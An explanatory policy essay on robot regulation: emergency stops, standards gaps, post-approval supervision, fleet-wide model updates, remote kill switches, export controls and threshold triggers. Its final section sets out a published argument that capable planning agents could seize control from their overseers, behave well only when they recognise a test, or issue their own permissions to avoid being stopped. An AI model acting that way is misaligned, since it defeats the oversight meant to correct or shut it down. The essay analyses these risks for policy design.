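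According to the proposal in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that balance as they move. The standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

An emergency stop normally cuts the power, which makes a humanoid fall. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger a protective movement, so a humanoid could crouch before it switches off. But the regulation also requires that a power failure must not create a hazard and that the machine must be stable enough not to fall. A humanoid with a dead battery can't fully meet these requirements. If one of the regulation's aims is technically impossible to meet,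 the manufacturer has to get as close as it can.

How close is close enough? A standard could answer this with numbers, such as how many seconds a backup battery must last and how quickly the robot must crouch. It could also keep people at a distance. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could land anywhere in a circle of about

π × 1.7² ≈ 9 square metres

But someone who had to stay outside that circle couldn't take a tool from the robot's hand. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* describes the same problem: today's industrial robots stop when a person gets too close, but a humanoid is valuable largely because it touches things.

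ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes, where children may be near them. The service-robot standard is more relevant there, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard's new edition was still awaiting final approval. Two leaders of the US delegation for ISO 25785-1 work for the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. They probably know as much as anyone about how robots fall, but their employers would benefit from a standard that their robots already meet.

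Companies can legally ignore an ISO standard. Franklin expects most to follow it anyway, because customers and regulators may demand certification.

### Supervision after approval

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, supervision continues after approval. Before authorising a self-driving car, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government assesses this using safety principles, which must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company with a good reputation and sound finances is then responsible for how the car drives for as long as the authorisation lasts.

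The government must monitor how authorised cars perform and publish a report every year. It can demand information, fine the company, order it to correct a problem, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

This model suits machines whose software changes every week, because the company has to keep meeting the standard after each update. However, the full scheme isn't due to start until the second half of 2027, so nobody knows how willing ministers will be to suspend a popular service.

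It would also be harder to apply to general-purpose robots. A car has one main task, and regulators can judge it against traffic laws and millions of human drivers. A humanoid might both lift patients and unload lorries. The government could authorise it for one task at a time, comparing it with a nurse for lifting patients and a warehouse worker for unloading lorries. That would probably be safer than a single approval for "general use", but it would need many more assessments.

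### A new model in old machines

Laws about the most powerful AI models mostly focus on developers and computing power, while laws about machines focus on the product. Both may fail to cover a general model that an update installs in many existing machines. For example, a manufacturer could sell 60,000 warehouse robots that follow fixed routes, then replace their program overnight with a general model from an AI company.

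| Law | What brings it into effect | Would anyone have to examine the model in these robots? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | No. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't have to test each machine |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Supplying such a model, with the strictest duties generally starting at 10^25 calculations | No. The developer of a model above that level must assess large-scale risks, but not each use |
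| EU Machinery Regulation | Selling a machine or substantially modifying it | Usually only the manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Using a self-driving car on the road | No, because it covers only road vehicles |

The Machinery Regulation does treat anyone who makes a *substantial modification* as a new manufacturer, with a duty to assess the machine again. An update can be a substantial modification, but only if it meets three conditions:

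- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new protective devices that change the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The warehouse update fails the first condition if the manufacturer planned it. If another company installed the model, the update might still fail the third, because software can make a robot less predictable without requiring a new guard. The manufacturer must correct or recall robots it has reason to believe break the rules, but this depends on the manufacturer noticing the problem. If the update changed a safety system that learns, the manufacturer would normally have to inform the outside body that certified the system.

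The AI Act has a more general rule that a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment, but the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry that rule over. The act also treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. A model that only chooses movements may therefore fall outside both laws.

The claim about the gap is largely right for robots and other machinery, but wrong for self-driving cars. The British act would hold the responsible company to the same safety standard after an update, and international vehicle rules require manufacturers to check whether an update affects a car's approval. The gap is also less dangerous when old machines have physical limits. An update can't make the warehouse robots stronger or remove a mechanical speed limiter, but it can give 60,000 robots more autonomy and a common source of failure overnight.

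A government could close much of the gap by requiring companies to notify the regulator before installing a new model in more than, say, 1,000 machines that can injure people. The regulator could then decide whether the combination of model and machine needs an outside test.

### Recall and remote stopping

Under EU law, a *withdrawal* keeps a product still in the supply chain from reaching customers, while a *recall* gets it back from people who already have it. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its machines don't comply with the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If the machines are dangerous, it must also inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold them.

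For ten years, manufacturers, importers and distributors must be able to identify the businesses in the supply chain that they bought machines from or sold them to. They don't have to record the final buyer. If a shop sells a humanoid robot to a family, the authorities can trace it to the shop but may then have to rely on the family seeing a recall announcement. A register that included owners would help, as would a software update that displayed a warning on the robot.

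Russell proposed recalls in which an unsafe system leaves the market until the company fixes it. Recalls take time, and a company can stop connected machines much faster with a remote command. Under the Machinery Regulation, a supervisor must be able, where relevant, to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely or move them to a safe position. The supervisor is normally the operator, so a government that wanted its own stop command would need a separate law.

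A central off-switch can itself cause a disaster, because someone who steals the key, or an official who uses it by mistake, could stop every machine at once. The San Francisco outage showed that stopped cars can delay an ambulance, and humanoid robots might fall unless the command made them crouch first.

Suppose one switch can stop 50,000 robots, and there is a one in a thousand chance each year that somebody misuses it or triggers it by mistake. A company could divide the robots into ten groups with separate keys. If the keys are independent, an accidental stop of all ten groups becomes practically impossible. The chance that at least one group stops rises to about 1% a year, but the other groups keep working.

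In a real emergency, separate switches have a disadvantage. If each works 99% of the time, the chance that all ten work is

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Whether one switch controls all 50,000 robots or ten switches control 5,000 each, an average of 500 robots fail to shut down. A single switch rarely fails, but when it does, all 50,000 keep running. With ten switches, at least one is more likely to fail, but that usually leaves only 5,000 running. Ten switches are generally better, unless even a few thousand robots could do irreparable harm.

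Another option is to have each robot stop safely unless it receives a new permission every 24 hours. This works even if someone blocks the stop command, but a long failure of the server that issues permissions would stop the whole fleet. The AI that this system is meant to stop must not have access to the server, or it could issue permissions itself and keep the robots running.

### Import and export controls

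Governments have also begun to regulate robots for national security reasons. In July 2026, the United States listed foreign-made advanced robots as a national security concern. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence for certain legged robots.

If China's export licences for robots work like its other licences for goods with possible military uses, exporters will have to name the buyer and the intended use. Chinese officials could then count exports by model and country. But importing countries won't necessarily see those figures, and the licences don't cover robots sold within China, which may be the majority.

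The American listing is based on a robot's country of origin, although an American robot with the same software fault as a foreign one would be just as dangerous. The listing may alert officials to a foreign company that could control many machines through updates, but it doesn't show how many robots are in use, how often they act without approval, or whether they injure people.

Import controls can change how many robots share software. If a ban on foreign robots led buyers to a single domestic supplier, one fault could affect more machines than before. Customs officers can't monitor shared software at the border, because a company can send a new model over the internet to robots that arrived years earlier.

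### Triggers for stricter rules

A *trigger* is a measured level, set in advance, at which a stricter rule takes effect. AI companies similarly promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A legal trigger needs to specify what to measure, who measures it, what level counts, what happens at that level, and when the rule ends. For example, a statement that the government will consider further measures if robots become widespread specifies none of these.

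People who disagree about how soon robots will become common can still agree on a rule that takes effect when the number of robots reaches a set level, such as 100,000. Those who expect robots to remain rare for thirty years should expect the rule to cost almost nothing for decades, and those who expect them to be common within five years would have a rule ready. But both groups still have to agree on the level, and legislators can change it later if an industry lobbies hard enough.

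#### The EU's version

The Machinery Regulation already has something like a trigger for stricter rules, but with no numerical threshold. Every five years, EU countries must send the Commission data on accidents and "serious close calls" involving machines on the Regulation's list and any others that concern them. The Commission can add a type of machine to Part A of the list, which requires an outside assessment, if it poses a serious risk and meets at least one other condition. One of these is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, so humanoid robots might qualify.

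The corrected deadline for the first data was July 2025, so the next deadline is July 2030. If the number of robots doubles every year, it will grow 32-fold between reports. A country that is worried sooner can ask for an immediate assessment. This discretion makes the system harder to game than a fixed numerical threshold would be, but it also makes decisions easier to put off.

#### An illustration with three levels

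The following levels are invented, and no government has proposed them. They apply to robots heavy or strong enough to seriously injure someone. The number of robots is the total in one country that run the same model or a close variant. A supplier reaches a level when it meets the required number of robots and at least one of the other two conditions.

| Level | Robots running the model | Physical actions that no person approves | Share of robots in one essential service | New rule |
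| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | Over 10% | Over 10% | Monthly reports of software versions, hours worked and near misses |
| 2 | 10,000 | Over 50% | Over 25% | An outside test of each new model, followed by a week's trial in 1% of the robots |
| 3 | 100,000 | Over 90% | Over 50% | Government approval of each new model, and a tested plan for three days without the robots |

The levels leave out two of the five measurements of a physical footprint. The weight limit is a proxy for energy, and the share in an essential service only roughly indicates dependence. The levels would also be wrong for laboratories, where a few machines can matter more than 100,000 delivery robots.

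In the warehouse example, the number of robots running the model would jump from zero to 60,000 overnight. If most of their actions needed no approval, the supplier would go straight to level 2. The count must therefore include robots due to receive the update. Otherwise, the stricter rule would apply only after the update was finished.

At level 2, the supplier would first try the model in 600 robots. If each worked eight hours a day for a week, they would accumulate

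600 × 8 × 7 = 33,600 hours

A week without a dangerous fault would show, with 95% confidence, that such faults happen less often than about once in 11,200 hours. The trial would probably find at least one fault if the true rate were once in 20,000 hours, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that happens once in 100 million hours. A trial can therefore catch common faults, but level 3 also needs other protections.

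Rules also take time to prepare. If the level 3 rules take a year to prepare and the number of robots doubles every year, work on them has to start when there are 50,000 robots.

#### How companies could game it

A company near a threshold could divide its robots among several subsidiaries to stay below it. Counting robots by model, as the illustration does, makes that pointless. The supplier might then rename the model or alter it slightly for each customer, so the regulator would need to count models with a common origin as one.

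Human approval is even easier to fake, since an employee can click "approve" hundreds of times an hour without checking anything. The regulator could count an approval only if the employee had enough time and information to refuse, and could test this by occasionally inserting an obviously bad request.

A trigger based on ability has the opposite problem, because the developer benefits from a low score. China's draft plan for humanoid standards includes a method for grading robots' capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Regulators could use these grades to decide when a robot needs stricter checks, but a manufacturer might then submit a deliberately clumsy version for testing and improve it with an update afterwards.

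Companies will have to do most of the counting, since they have the data. Regulators can check a random sample against the robots' own logs and set the fine for false figures well above the cost of complying with the stricter rule. Regulators should also choose the outside tester, even if the company pays, because a tester who depends on a company for repeat business may hesitate to fail its robots.

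### A ban on agents that nobody can test safely

All of these approaches assume that someone can learn enough from a test to decide what to allow. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in Science in April 2024 by Michael Cohen and four colleagues, argues that this assumption will be false for some future AI systems and proposes forbidding developers to build them. Cohen's co-authors include Bengio and Russell, who had testified to the Senate nine months earlier.

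The ban would cover sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, which compare possible plans and choose the one they expect to achieve their goal best over a long period. If such an agent's goal is to receive a reward that people control, those people might withhold the reward or switch the agent off. A capable enough agent could therefore get more reward in the long run by taking control away from them.

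Testing an agent is dangerous if the test gives it a real opportunity to take control. Without that opportunity, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may have recognised the test or concluded that resistance would fail. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to build a dangerously capable agent of this kind, and then control those resources.

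The finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use supports part of this argument, but it doesn't show that any current model is planning to take control.

One objection is that it is unclear which systems the stricter rules should cover. A program that schedules a shipping company's routes for the next year plans over a long period but cannot resist anyone. A language model trained only on short tasks might pursue a goal for weeks if other software keeps prompting it. A threshold based on computing power is a poor substitute for a definition because better algorithms let developers build the same agent with less computing power.

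The argument also assumes that a capable agent would try to maximise its reward. Training might instead produce a system with a collection of habits, most of them harmless, that doesn't take its reward into account. Someone would have to verify that a system is like this before relying on it, and developers can't yet do so reliably.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control suggests that a regulator could limit what an agent is able to do, instead of trying to discover its goals. An agent that can read a power station's data but can't operate its switches is safer to test than one with full control. This is a good reason to begin with narrow permissions, but the regulator must still decide what to do when a company wants to widen them. The agent's behaviour without access to the switches may not reliably predict its behaviour with access.

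A national ban could also push development abroad, and companies would have a strong incentive to evade it because long-term planning is commercially valuable. AI agents already carry out software tasks that take people many hours. Regulators would ban useful products if they set the threshold too low, but setting it too high might mean the ban came after the first dangerous agent.

The ban might restrict robots less than it first appears. Folding laundry or moving boxes requires planning only minutes ahead, and a person or a simpler program can decide what the robot does next week. The ban would most affect systems that run factories, power grids or supply chains for months with little supervision, which are also the systems that could do most to make AI self-sufficient. A robot doesn't need a long-term plan to hurt someone, however, so the ban would do nothing about a bad update or a stolen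 password.
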